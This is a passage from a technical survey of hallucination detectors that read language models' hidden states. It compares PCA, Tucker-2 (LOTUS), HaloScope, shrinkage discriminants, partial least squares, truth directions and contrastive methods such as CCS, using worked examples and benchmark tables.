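| Last | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| Oracle | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.012 |
| Gain from the layer | 0.042 | 0.055 | |

The compressed oracle-layer network scores 0.938, which is 0.030 higher than the uncompressed last-layer network's 0.908. The change of layer adds 0.042 and compression subtracts 0.012, so the improvement comes from the layer. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that it came from compression.

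The compressed network's lead also depends on which last-layer probe it is compared with. Logistic regression with a strong penalty scores 0.921 on the last layer, which cuts the lead to 0.017. Part of that remaining lead comes from picking the oracle layer after seeing the scores.

Compression lowers the score most on FaithDial, by 0.046 at the last layer and 0.021 at the oracle layer. On the other two datasets, the drop is between 0.007 and 0.018.

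The results are similar for linear probes on the base models. Lee and colleagues reduced the oracle layer's states to 100 dimensions with a truncated singular value decomposition, which is equivalent to PCA when the data are centred. AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.929, which is still above the uncompressed last layer (0.918) but below the uncompressed halfway layer (0.941).

With five dimensions, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.795, compared with 0.940 for the full state. The mean-shift direction accounts for less than 3% of the variance, so the first few components can easily miss most of that direction. But an average direction in a 4,096-entry state accounts for only 0.024%. The state may therefore vary much more along the mean-shift direction than along most others, which would explain why 100 components preserve so much of the signal.

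*HD-NDEs* (2025) also reports better detection with less compression. The method takes the last-layer state of every token, reduces each one with PCA to save computation, and treats the sequence as a path. It then models the path with neural differential equations, which are networks that learn how a quantity changes over time. On Vicuna-13B, accuracy rose as the method kept more PCA components, and 1,024 worked best.

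The same paper contains a good example of how PCA can mislead. It compares a correct and an incorrect answer that end in the same words, and reduces each token's state to one dimension. The states of the final tokens then look almost identical, which the paper takes as evidence that they contain little information about an error earlier in the sentence. That may well be true, but one component is a poor test of it, because the difference could lie in any of the thousands of directions that PCA discarded.

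### Compressing several layers at once

LOTUS, which Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim introduced in October 2026 in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, compresses nine layers together. The name stands for Low-rank Order-statistic Tucker-based Subspace learning. It works as follows:

1. It takes the hidden states of all the answer's tokens from layers 15 to 23, counting from zero.
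2. For every layer and every entry of the hidden state, it condenses the values across tokens into three summaries: the maximum, the 95th and 5th percentiles, and the same two percentiles of the change from one layer to the next.
3. It rescales each value by its median and spread in the training set and clips outliers, because a few entries of the hidden state are so large that they would otherwise dominate the compression.
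4. It compresses each summary with a Tucker-2 factorization, described below.
5. A random forest classifies the result. This is an average of many decision trees (here 200), each of which repeatedly splits the answers according to whether one feature exceeds a threshold.

The summaries make answers of different lengths comparable, and a maximum can pick up an unusual value wherever it occurs. But the three summaries together are still very large, with 154,112 numbers per answer for Qwen2.5-7B.

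Each summary is a table X with a row for each layer and a column for each entry. The Tucker-2 factorization compresses the rows and columns separately:

G = AᵀXB

For the maxima in Qwen2.5-7B, X is 9 by 3,584, A is 9 by 5 and B is 3,584 by 64, so G is 5 by 64. Each column of A is a pattern across layers. One might be close to an average of all nine layers, and another might contrast early layers with late ones. Each column of B is a pattern across the entries of the hidden state. Each number in G measures how strongly one entry pattern follows one layer pattern. The columns of A are the leading eigenvectors of the sum of XXᵀ over all training answers, and those of B are the leading eigenvectors of the sum of XᵀX, so computing A and B doesn't require labels.

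The maxima and the percentiles each yield 5 × 64 = 320 numbers, and the changes between layers yield 4 × 64 = 256. The random forest therefore receives 896 numbers.

One could also flatten X into a single long vector and apply ordinary PCA. To get 320 numbers from the maxima, PCA would need 9 × 3,584 × 320 coefficients, about 10.3 million, while Tucker-2 needs 9 × 5 + 3,584 × 64, about 229,000. Over all three summaries, the totals are 45.6 million for PCA and 1.15 million for Tucker-2. Tucker-2 needs fewer because it is restricted to directions that combine one layer pattern with one entry pattern, while PCA can use any direction. The difference affects storage, computation and how reliably the directions can be estimated from limited data, but not the number of features the classifier has to handle.

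### LOTUS against HARP and ACT-ViT

Sharma and colleagues tested all three detectors in the free-generation setting, with ten sampled answers per question and no question shared between training and test sets. These are the average AUROCs over five random splits:

| Model and detector | NQ Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARP | 0.677 | 0.775 | 0.888 | 0.799 |
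| Qwen2.5-7B, ACT-ViT | 0.791 | 0.854 | 0.928 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LOTUS | 0.793 | 0.878 | 0.917 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARP | 0.806 | 0.796 | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ACT-ViT | 0.830 | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LOTUS | 0.854 | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.825 |

LOTUS beats HARP in all eight combinations of dataset and model, by 0.071 on average. It beats ACT-ViT in six, but two of those wins are effectively ties. LOTUS leads by only 0.001 on TruthfulQA with Llama and by 0.002 on NQ Open with Qwen, where the standard deviation across splits is more than 0.05.

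ACT-ViT wins on TriviaQA with both models, by 0.011 and 0.031. TriviaQA is by far the largest dataset, with 99,600 answers per model, and a classifier that learns its compression from labels should gain most from that much data. ACT-ViT's training inputs for TriviaQA take up 106 to 122 gigabytes, compared with 29 to 33 for LOTUS. ACT-ViT ran with 20 token positions instead of its default 100. Using 100 on Qwen raised its score from 0.828 to 0.841 on TyDiQA and from 0.854 to 0.857 on TruthfulQA, both still below LOTUS.

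The comparison with HARP changes the layer, the treatment of tokens, the compression and the classifier all at once. HARP reads only the last layer, which may matter a lot. In a separate test on Qwen, Sharma and colleagues took the maxima from one layer at a time, reduced them to 64 features and fitted a logistic regression. On TyDiQA, AUROC was 0.882 at layer 17 and 0.833 at the last layer. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 0.875 and 0.834. The last layer was therefore 0.04 to 0.05 worse, with the same compression at every layer. Bhatnagar and colleagues had also found a peak before the last layer on generated answers, but did not report the size of the gap.

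On TruthfulQA, though, much of what the probe detects may be wording. Sharma and colleagues also tested the input embeddings, which depend only on which tokens the answer contains, and these scored 0.823, nearly as high as the last layer.

LOTUS uses the same nine layers for Qwen and Llama, but they suit Qwen better. For Llama, layers 3 to 11 scored 0.916 on TruthfulQA and layers 7 to 15 scored 0.856 on TyDiQA, compared with 0.894 and 0.825 for layers 15 to 23 in the same test. LOTUS's Llama scores in the main comparison are therefore probably lower than they could be.

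### How much the factorization contributes

Sharma and colleagues also replaced Tucker-2 with other ways of producing 896 features, while keeping the summaries and the random forest:

| Compression | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker-2, nine layers | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.825 |
| PCA, nine layers | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.820 |
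| PCA, best single layer | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Random projection, nine layers | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.772 |

With all the training data, the AUROCs of Tucker-2 and PCA differ by at most 0.008. PCA on one layer does about as well as either, so combining nine layers adds little. Keeping one layer pattern per summary instead of five, which leaves 192 features, lowers AUROC by at most 0.012 and raises it slightly in one case. The factorization compresses the states efficiently, but it can't explain most of LOTUS's lead over HARP.

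A random projection multiplies the summaries by a matrix of random numbers, so it needs no fitting. It scores 0.024 to 0.052 below Tucker-2. High-variance directions therefore carry more usable information about errors than random ones, which is the assumption behind PCA. Part of the gap may come from the classifier, because a random forest splits on one feature at a time, which works badly when every feature is a random mixture of all the others.

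This is consistent with HARP's ablation, in which directions that barely affect the logits beat random ones, because hidden states can vary a lot along a direction that has little effect on the logits.

Tucker-2 has far fewer coefficients to estimate than PCA, which might give it an advantage when training data are scarce. The evidence for this is mixed. Sharma and colleagues trained on between 5% and 50% of the questions in the training set, making 16 comparisons across the two models and two datasets. Tucker-2 did better in 11, by up to 0.051, and PCA did better in five, by up to 0.012. Tucker-2's average advantage was largest with 10% of the questions, at 0.027. On TruthfulQA with Llama, Tucker-2 did better at every reduced size.

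These tests are limited evidence about what happens when only labels are scarce, because each run refitted the compression on the smaller training set and so had fewer unlabelled answers as well as fewer labelled ones. In several of the smallest runs, PCA couldn't produce 896 features, because it can't find more components than there are answers. A developer with 200 labelled answers and 20,000 unlabelled ones could fit PCA on all of them, which might remove PCA's disadvantage.

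The choice of classifier matters more than the choice between Tucker-2 and PCA. Replacing the random forest with logistic regression lowered LOTUS's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 on three datasets and raised it by less than 0.01 on TriviaQA. Overfitting is a likely cause of the drops. TriviaQA has the most training data, and on TruthfulQA and NQ Open, logistic regression did better with any one of the three summaries than with all 896 features. Sharma and colleagues also standardized the features first, which gives low-variance components as much weight as high-variance ones, much as whitening does. Logistic regression evidently still needs a well-chosen penalty, even after compression from 154,112 numbers to 896.

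A fixed number of features helps a detector work on a different model. LOTUS produces 896 numbers for both Qwen and Llama, though the same position means something different in each. To translate between them, Sharma and colleagues ran the same answers through both models and fitted a linear map from one set of features to the other, which needs no labels. A detector trained on Qwen then scored 0.874 on Llama's TruthfulQA answers, close to the 0.892 of a detector trained on Llama. On TyDiQA, the Qwen detector scored 0.773 and the Llama detector 0.825. Without the map, the Qwen detector scored 0.637 on TruthfulQA and 0.488 on TyDiQA.

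### HaloScope: no correctness labels at all

PCA and Tucker-2 compress hidden states without labels, but the classifier trained on the result still needs them. *HaloScope* (2024), by Du, Xiao and Li, is designed to train the classifier without labels too. It collects unlabelled answers that a model has produced in ordinary use, some truthful and some hallucinated, and factorizes their hidden states with a singular value decomposition. It estimates whether each answer is truthful or hallucinated from the answer's position in the resulting subspace, then trains a binary classifier on these estimates in place of labels.

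The method works only if the subspace separates truthful answers from hallucinated ones. The factorization does not guarantee this, because the hidden states may vary most with the topic of the question or the style of the answer.

In Sharma and colleagues' tests, HaloScope's AUROC ranged from 0.515 to 0.742 and averaged 0.65, compared with 0.86 for LOTUS. This gap mostly reflects the value of labels, so it isn't a fair measure of the subspace. Against five other methods that don't train on labels, including perplexity and semantic entropy, HaloScope came first in two of eight combinations of dataset and model, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA with Llama. On TriviaQA with Qwen, it scored 0.742, slightly below perplexity at 0.754.

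Lee and colleagues measured an average of 0.606 for HaloScope on their three datasets. As with CLAP and the ICR Probe, they applied it to paired examples, although it was designed for generated answers. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.576, compared with 0.795 for their logistic regression on five dimensions. That regression also used only high-variance directions, but it learned their weights from labels. The two methods may have differed in other ways, such as the number of directions, but the result suggests that the leading directions contain useful information that is hard to identify without labels.

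Some evidence suggests that hallucinated answers differ from correct ones even before anyone labels them. In Qwen's answers to TyDiQA, Sharma and colleagues found that the hidden states of hallucinated answers spread over more directions than those of correct answers. In layers 15 to 23, their effective rank was about twice that of an equal number of correct answers, and still 1.5 to 1.6 times as high when both groups came from the same questions. But the size of this difference is a poor guide to where a detector will work well. The difference was largest at the input embeddings, where a single-layer probe scored only 0.765, compared with an average of 0.868 for layers 15 to 23.

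## Compression guided by labels

Unlike PCA, several classical methods use the labels to choose which directions of the hidden state to keep.

### The mean shift and Fisher's discriminant

The simplest label-guided compression reduces each hidden state to a single number. Let μ_1 be the average hidden state of hallucinated examples, μ_0 the average of correct ones, and δ = μ_1 − μ_0 the mean-shift direction. The detector scores a hidden state h by δ·h. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth*.

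The mean shift ignores how the states vary within each group. Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936, corrects for that variation:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how states vary around their own group's average. The direction w has the largest gap between the group averages relative to the spread within the groups.

Suppose a hidden state has two features, h_1 and h_2. Within each group, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The average of h_1 is higher by 1 for hallucinated answers, while h_2 has the same average in both groups. For example, h_1 might reflect both errors and the topic of the question, and h_2 almost only the topic. If the features are normally distributed, the AUROC of any linear score is

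Φ( gap between averages / (√2 · standard deviation within a group) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two groups of equal size, the results are:

| Direction | Score | Gap | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | h_1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fisher's discriminant | h_1 − 0.9·h_2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| First principal component | 0.75·h_1 + 0.66·h_2 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 0.65 |
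| What remains without the mean shift | h_2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Subtracting 0.9·h_2 doesn't change the gap between the two groups' averages, because h_2 has the same average in both. But it cancels most of the noise that the two features share, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19. This raises AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95, even though h_2 can't detect errors by itself.

Reducing the states to one dimension with PCA would keep the first component, which contains all the shared noise, and discard the second, which has an AUROC of 0.92.

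### Why the covariance needs shrinkage

The example assumes we know the covariance exactly. A hidden state with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and Lee and colleagues had only about 3,300 TruthfulQA examples in each round of training. Many correlations in such a sample are due to chance. If h_1 and h_2 were really uncorrelated but the sample showed a correlation of 0.9, Fisher's formula would still subtract 0.9·h_2. This would add noise and lower AUROC from 0.76 to 0.70.

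With fewer examples than entries, the estimated Σ doesn't even have an inverse. Shrinkage solves both problems by mixing the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

Σ_γ = (1 − γ)·Σ + γ·τ·I

Here τ is the average variance per entry, I is the identity matrix, and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the result is the mean-shift direction, and at γ = 0 it is Fisher's discriminant, if the inverse exists. In the example, γ = 0.5 gives the score h_1 − 0.45·h_2 and an AUROC of 0.87. This is lower than Fisher's 0.95 because shrinkage has no benefit when the covariance is known exactly.

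An intermediate amount of shrinkage works best on real hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested 13 amounts of shrinkage and the pure mean shift on three instruction-tuned models, using true and false answers supplied by TruthfulQA. The AUROC peaked at 0.960 to 0.968, close to γ = 0.5. The pure mean shift had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89 across this task and a second one, telling positive reviews from negative ones.

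Sadeghi and Becker also worked out that, when there are fewer examples than entries, the direction becomes perpendicular to all the variation within the training groups as γ approaches 0. Every training example in a group then gets the same score, so the probe looks perfect on its training data, but new examples may not get the same scores.

Regularized logistic regression makes a similar compromise. When the penalty is very strong, the weights are tiny and every example gets nearly the same predicted probability, so the log loss moves the weights along the difference between the group averages (the mean-shift direction). With a weaker penalty, the weights also adjust to the covariance.

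This also helps explain why whitening hurt performance so much in Lee and colleagues' experiment. After whitening, the mean-shift direction is equivalent to Fisher's discriminant without shrinkage, and a strong penalty keeps logistic regression close to that direction. The resulting AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.834 for the mean shift on the original states, which suggests that correcting for a badly estimated covariance can be worse than ignoring it.

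### The mean shift in real hidden states

Lee and colleagues compared these probes on the best layer of each model. Their AUROCs, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, are:

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
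| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |

(Two of the paper's tables also use the name "Fisher" for the 0.834, but it comes from the mean shift without any correction for covariance.)

The mean shift does surprisingly well for a single direction with less than 3% of the variance. Its improvement over chance is 78% of that of logistic regression without a penalty. Lee and colleagues conclude that the mean shift overwhelmingly dominates the signal. That is too strong if they mean that the rest of the signal hardly matters, because the mean shift alone misorders 16.6% of pairs of hallucinated and correct texts, compared with 4.8% for the best probe.

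The worked example suggests that the other directions help by cancelling noise. Using the second feature to cancel noise widens the gap between the groups from 1 to 2.3 standard deviations, even though that feature has no mean shift of its own. If the scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.834 would correspond to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations, and 0.952 to about 2.4.

The 0.499 is much less informative than it looks. For any linear score w·h, the gap between the group averages is w·δ, so removing the mean shift makes the gap zero for every w. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the groups have equal averages, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant one, for any convex loss such as log loss. Logistic regression therefore gives every example the same score. This would happen with any labels, such as whether a text is about sport. The result also doesn't show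 that the other directions are useless, since removing the mean shift in the example leaves an AUROC of 0.5 too.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when the two groups have equal averages, because the groups' distributions can differ in shape. But a logistic probe fitted to the optimum has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its training data, so it can't reveal such differences.

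A nonlinear classifier could use differences between the groups other than their averages, but Lee and colleagues' neural network with dropout stayed within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine combinations. This is good evidence that the groups differ mainly in their averages. The researchers also report that the variances along the groups' principal components correlate at 0.96 or more, but this is weaker evidence because both lists of variances run from largest to smallest, and any two steeply falling lists will correlate strongly.

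Shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between the mean shift and the best probe, leaving a difference of 0.032. Lee and colleagues suggest this difference comes from non-normal distributions or from the logistic penalty acting as a kind of feature selection. The amount of shrinkage is a simpler explanation. The Ledoit–Wolf method they used sets γ to estimate the covariance accurately, but they chose the logistic penalty for its detection performance. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the discriminant that Sadeghi and Becker tested reached 0.960, and Lee and colleagues' logistic regression reached 0.953. The two studies split the data differently, so which one scored higher means little, but a discriminant with well-chosen shrinkage seems able to match logistic regression.

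The size of the mean shift also roughly indicates which layers are useful. At each layer, Aiersilan divided the distance between the group averages by the spread within the groups. For Llama on TruthfulQA, this ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off where the probes did best. The ratio is less useful for choosing among good layers, because it ignores how much noise a probe could cancel. That may be why choosing layers by a similar ratio was barely better than using the halfway layer in Lee and colleagues' LayerMix tests.

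### Reading an error and changing it

The best direction for detecting errors is not necessarily the best one for influencing the model. In the worked example, Fisher's discriminant uses h_2 only to cancel noise. Pushing a hidden state along Fisher's direction would also change h_2, which is unrelated to errors.

Sadeghi and Becker found this difference in practice. They added a direction to the hidden states and measured how much it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. They adjusted the strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The discriminant with equal weighting (γ = 0.5), which was near the best setting for detection, had only 21% to 64% of the mean shift's effect. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B. The mean shift changed multiple-choice accuracy by up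 to 0.058, while the logistic regression's direction had a weaker, inconsistent effect.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares extends the mean shift to several dimensions:

1. It computes the mean shift and scores every training example along it.
2. For each entry of the hidden state, it fits a straight line that predicts the entry from this score, then subtracts the prediction.
3. It computes the mean shift of what is left, which gives the next direction.
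4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has k directions, and a classifier such as logistic regression learns from the k scores.

In the worked example, the first score is h_1. The straight line predicts 0.72·h_1 for the second feature, so the second score is h_2 − 0.72·h_1. A classifier can combine the two scores into h_1 − 0.9·h_2, which matches Fisher's 0.95. The method never inverts a covariance matrix, and with a small k it can fit far fewer patterns than a full probe.

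Lee and colleagues compared it with the truncated singular value decomposition, their PCA-like compression, on the best layer:

| Compression | Dimensions | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares | 2 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Partial least squares | 5 | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| Truncated decomposition | 100 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
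| None | 3,584 or 4,096 | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

Five directions chosen with labels beat 100 chosen without them, mostly because of FaithDial. Neither matches the full hidden state with a strong penalty.

With five dimensions, partial least squares, which uses labels, scores 0.926 on TruthfulQA, while the truncated decomposition, which doesn't, scores 0.795. Labels therefore help a great deal when a detector can keep very few dimensions. But developers rarely face such a limit, and with 100 dimensions the truncated decomposition reaches 0.925.

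### How many labels a projection needs

Directions chosen with labels can fit chance differences between the two classes, a risk PCA avoids because it doesn't use labels. Suppose we generate 200 vectors of 4,096 independent random numbers and label half of them as hallucinated at random. The averages of the two halves will differ slightly in every entry, and these differences add up, so the halves will be about nine standard deviations apart along the mean-shift direction. The AUROC will be practically 1 on these vectors but 0.5 on new ones. The effect would be smaller with real hidden states because their entries are correlated, but a developer must still compute the directions from training examples alone. Lee and colleagues recomputed the mean shift in every round of cross-validation for this reason.

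A label-guided projection can do better than a probe on the full hidden state when labels are scarce. In Lee and colleagues' tests, averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, partial least squares with three components beat logistic regression on the full hidden state when there were 200 or fewer labelled examples. With 500 or more, logistic regression did better.

A full probe has thousands of weights, and 200 examples are too few to determine most of them well. The three-component projection can learn little beyond the mean shift and its largest corrections. With more examples, the full probe can reliably estimate smaller corrections that the projection can't represent.

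The exact crossover probably depends on the penalty. Lee and colleagues don't report retuning it for each sample size, and a full probe with a better penalty might catch up before 500 examples.

### Keeping a few entries of the hidden state

A detector can also keep some of the original entries, which researchers often call neurons, instead of computing new directions. Lee and colleagues first trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. They ranked the entries by the size of their weights, kept the top ones and trained an ordinary L2-penalized probe on them:

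| Entries kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All (3,584 or 4,096) | 0.950 |
| Best 200 | 0.933 |
| Best 100 | 0.919 |
| Best 50 | 0.896 |
| Random 100 | 0.840 |

They report that 200 entries, about 5% of the hidden state, recover 98.3% of the full AUROC. This percentage is flattering because an AUROC of 0.5 requires no information at all. Measured from 0.5, the 200 entries keep 96% of the full probe's performance, and 100 random entries keep 76%. (The table describes the full probe as unregularized but gives it 0.950, while the decomposition gives an unregularized probe 0.928. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

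The good result for random entries suggests that information about errors is spread widely across the hidden state. The selection was also unstable, with only four of the 20 highest-ranked entries the same in all five rounds of cross-validation. When many entries contain similar information, small changes in the training data can determine which of them the L1 penalty keeps. The selected entries therefore make a compact detector, but they are not a fixed set of hallucination neurons.

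### Is truth two-dimensional?

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, claim that the difference between true and false statements lies in a two-dimensional subspace. They wanted to explain why probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" fail on sentences containing "not". They approximate a statement's hidden state as

h ≈ μ + t·g + t·p·s

where μ is the average for the topic, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors g and s are the two truth directions. The general direction g always points from false to true, whereas the polarity-sensitive direction s points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Least squares finds both from labelled statements.

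Subtracting the representations of false statements from those of true ones gives 2(g + s) for affirmative statements and 2(g − s) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns something close to g + s. If g and s are perpendicular and equally long, this direction can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if s is longer, it ranks the false ones above the true ones. The second dimension makes it possible to find a direction that separates true from false for both kinds of statement.

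Bürger and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using statements on six topics. The general direction separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. They then applied PCA to the average states of true and false statements for each topic, after removing differences between topics. Affirmative statements alone produced one important component, and adding negated ones produced two. Adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" didn't produce a third. The two components explained over 60% of the variance in these averages but only about 10% in the individual states.

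Lee and colleagues present their two-component partial least squares probe as a direct test of this claim. It scored 0.910, compared with 0.952 for the full hidden state, so two dimensions are not enough for the best detection on their data. This doesn't contradict Bürger and colleagues, who were looking for directions that keep working when the topic or grammar changes. Lee and colleagues' datasets also don't record whether a statement is negated, and the second component of partial least squares can serve to cancel noise, as it does in the worked example. Bürger and colleagues themselves found that statements about cities remained separable after they had removed both directions, and describe the subspace as *at least* two-dimensional.

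Their own detector combines the score along g with a score for whether the statement is negated, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. It doesn't use the second truth direction either. On unseen topics, its accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression on the full state and 92.2% for the mean shift. At least on short factual statements, a detector using two well-chosen numbers can be nearly as accurate as a probe on the full state.

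The two findings are also compatible in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models. On 45 pairs of affirmative statements read by Qwen2.5-1.5B, one direction had an AUROC of 0.938. Adding a second direction didn't help (0.931), but a probe on the full hidden state reached 0.989. A direction learned from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked true and false negated statements almost completely backwards. A general direction like g raised the score on negated statements to 0.954.

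The number of dimensions depends partly on what one counts. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 that together encode truth and negation. One separates statements by whether they would be true without the "not", as s does. Another separates affirmative from negated statements, a difference that Bürger and colleagues removed before counting. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fits separate directions for "is true" and "is false" and finds that they are not exact opposites, so it also needs more than one dimension.

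Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They measured both truth directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, s explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues chose for a closely related model, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, g became dominant and s faded. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing.

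One of their probes, trained on affirmative statements about cities, was almost perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. But up to layer 10 it ranked false negated statements above true ones, and it generalized well to negated statements only in the middle layers. Testing only on affirmative statements would have made layers 4 to 10 look as good as the middle ones.

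## Contrastive training

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones because its training data never separated truth from wording. One remedy is to train on matched true and false versions of the same text. Researchers call this contrastive training, but they also use the word for two other methods:

- Training on matched pairs is a choice of data. It works with any loss, and sometimes without labels.
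- A contrastive loss pulls hidden states of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. It needs labels, but the examples don't have to come in pairs.
- A contrastive score measures a hidden state's distance from the correct answers and from the hallucinated ones, then subtracts one distance from the other.

A detector can use any one of these without the other two, so readers can't infer much about how a detector works from the word "contrastive" in its paper's title.

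### Matched pairs

Matched pairs help because subtracting one version from the other cancels whatever they share. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is the sum of a topic value and a truth value, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If two topics have values of 5 and −3, the entry is 6 and −2 for the true statements, and 4 and −4 for the false ones. No threshold on this entry separates true from false, but the true version minus the false one is 2 for both topics.

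A deployed detector usually has only one version of an answer, so it can't cancel out the topic by comparing two versions. To do that, it would also have to generate the opposite version and compute its hidden states.

The false versions may also not resemble real errors closely. *PARALLAX* includes a probe trained on the difference between the hidden states of a response and those of a corrupted copy, with corruptions such as swapped names, altered numbers and flipped negations. On Llama-3.3-70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.710 on TruthfulQA but only 0.571 on RAGTruth. Training on a single kind of corruption gave 0.651 to 0.672 on TruthfulQA and 0.529 to 0.543 on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, which were trained on human labels of real responses, scored at least 0.879 on RAGTruth. The models and procedures differ, but training on planted errors seems to work much less well than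 training on natural ones.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used matched pairs to answer yes–no questions without any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Take the last token's hidden state from each text, by default at the last layer.
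3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word.
4. Train a linear probe with a sigmoid to give each text a probability of being true.

If the two probabilities are p_yes and p_no, the loss for one question is

(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have zero loss under the first term alone, but the second term raises its loss to 0.25. The first term similarly gives a loss of 1 to a probe that always outputs 0, which the second term alone would not penalize.

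This loss does not measure truth. Suppose half the questions are about sport and half about film, and a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for sport and 0 for film, with "No" reversed. Its loss is zero, although it has learned only the topic. A linear probe can do this only if the hidden states contain a feature that combines the topic with the answer word, but the loss does not favor truth over such a feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

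Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, its accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states. Training without labels therefore lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. The 71.2% is also slightly too high, because the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "Yes", and the evaluation used whichever choice gave higher accuracy.

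CCS was more robust to misleading prompts than the model's own answers were. When the prompt included a series of wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The paper also reports that CCS sometimes works best on middle layers, and that the first principal component of slightly modified hidden states often separates true answers from false ones. If PCA can replace the loss, the matched pairs probably account for most of CCS's accuracy.

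CCS has mostly done poorly in later tests on hallucination. In *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025), it was usually less accurate than asking the model directly. Lee and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.537 in their paired-example setting, and no dataset exceeded 0.564. One likely reason is that CCS was designed to choose between two answers to one question, which is easier than ranking texts about many different questions. The two texts in a CCS pair also differ by a single word, while a correct and a hallucinated dialogue response can differ throughout.

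### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla and colleagues introduced the standard contrastive loss for labelled data in 2020. Let z_i be the vector for example i, rescaled to length 1 so that the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. For one example, called the anchor, the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P|) · Σ_(p in P) log[ exp(z_i·z_p / τ) / Σ_(a ≠ i) exp(z_i·z_a / τ) ]

P is the set of other examples in the batch with the anchor's label, the sum in the denominator covers every example except the anchor, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is a softmax over the anchor's similarities. The loss is low when the anchor is much more similar to its own class than to the other class.

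Suppose an anchor has one neighbour of its own class at a cosine similarity of 0.8 and one of the other class at 0.2, with a temperature of 0.5. The exponentials are exp(1.6) ≈ 4.95 and exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, so the fraction is 4.95/6.44 ≈ 0.77 and the loss is about 0.26. With one neighbour of each class, only the gap between the two similarities matters, so if both are at 0.8, the fraction is one half and the loss is about 0.69. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 magnifies the gap and reduces the first loss to about 0.002.

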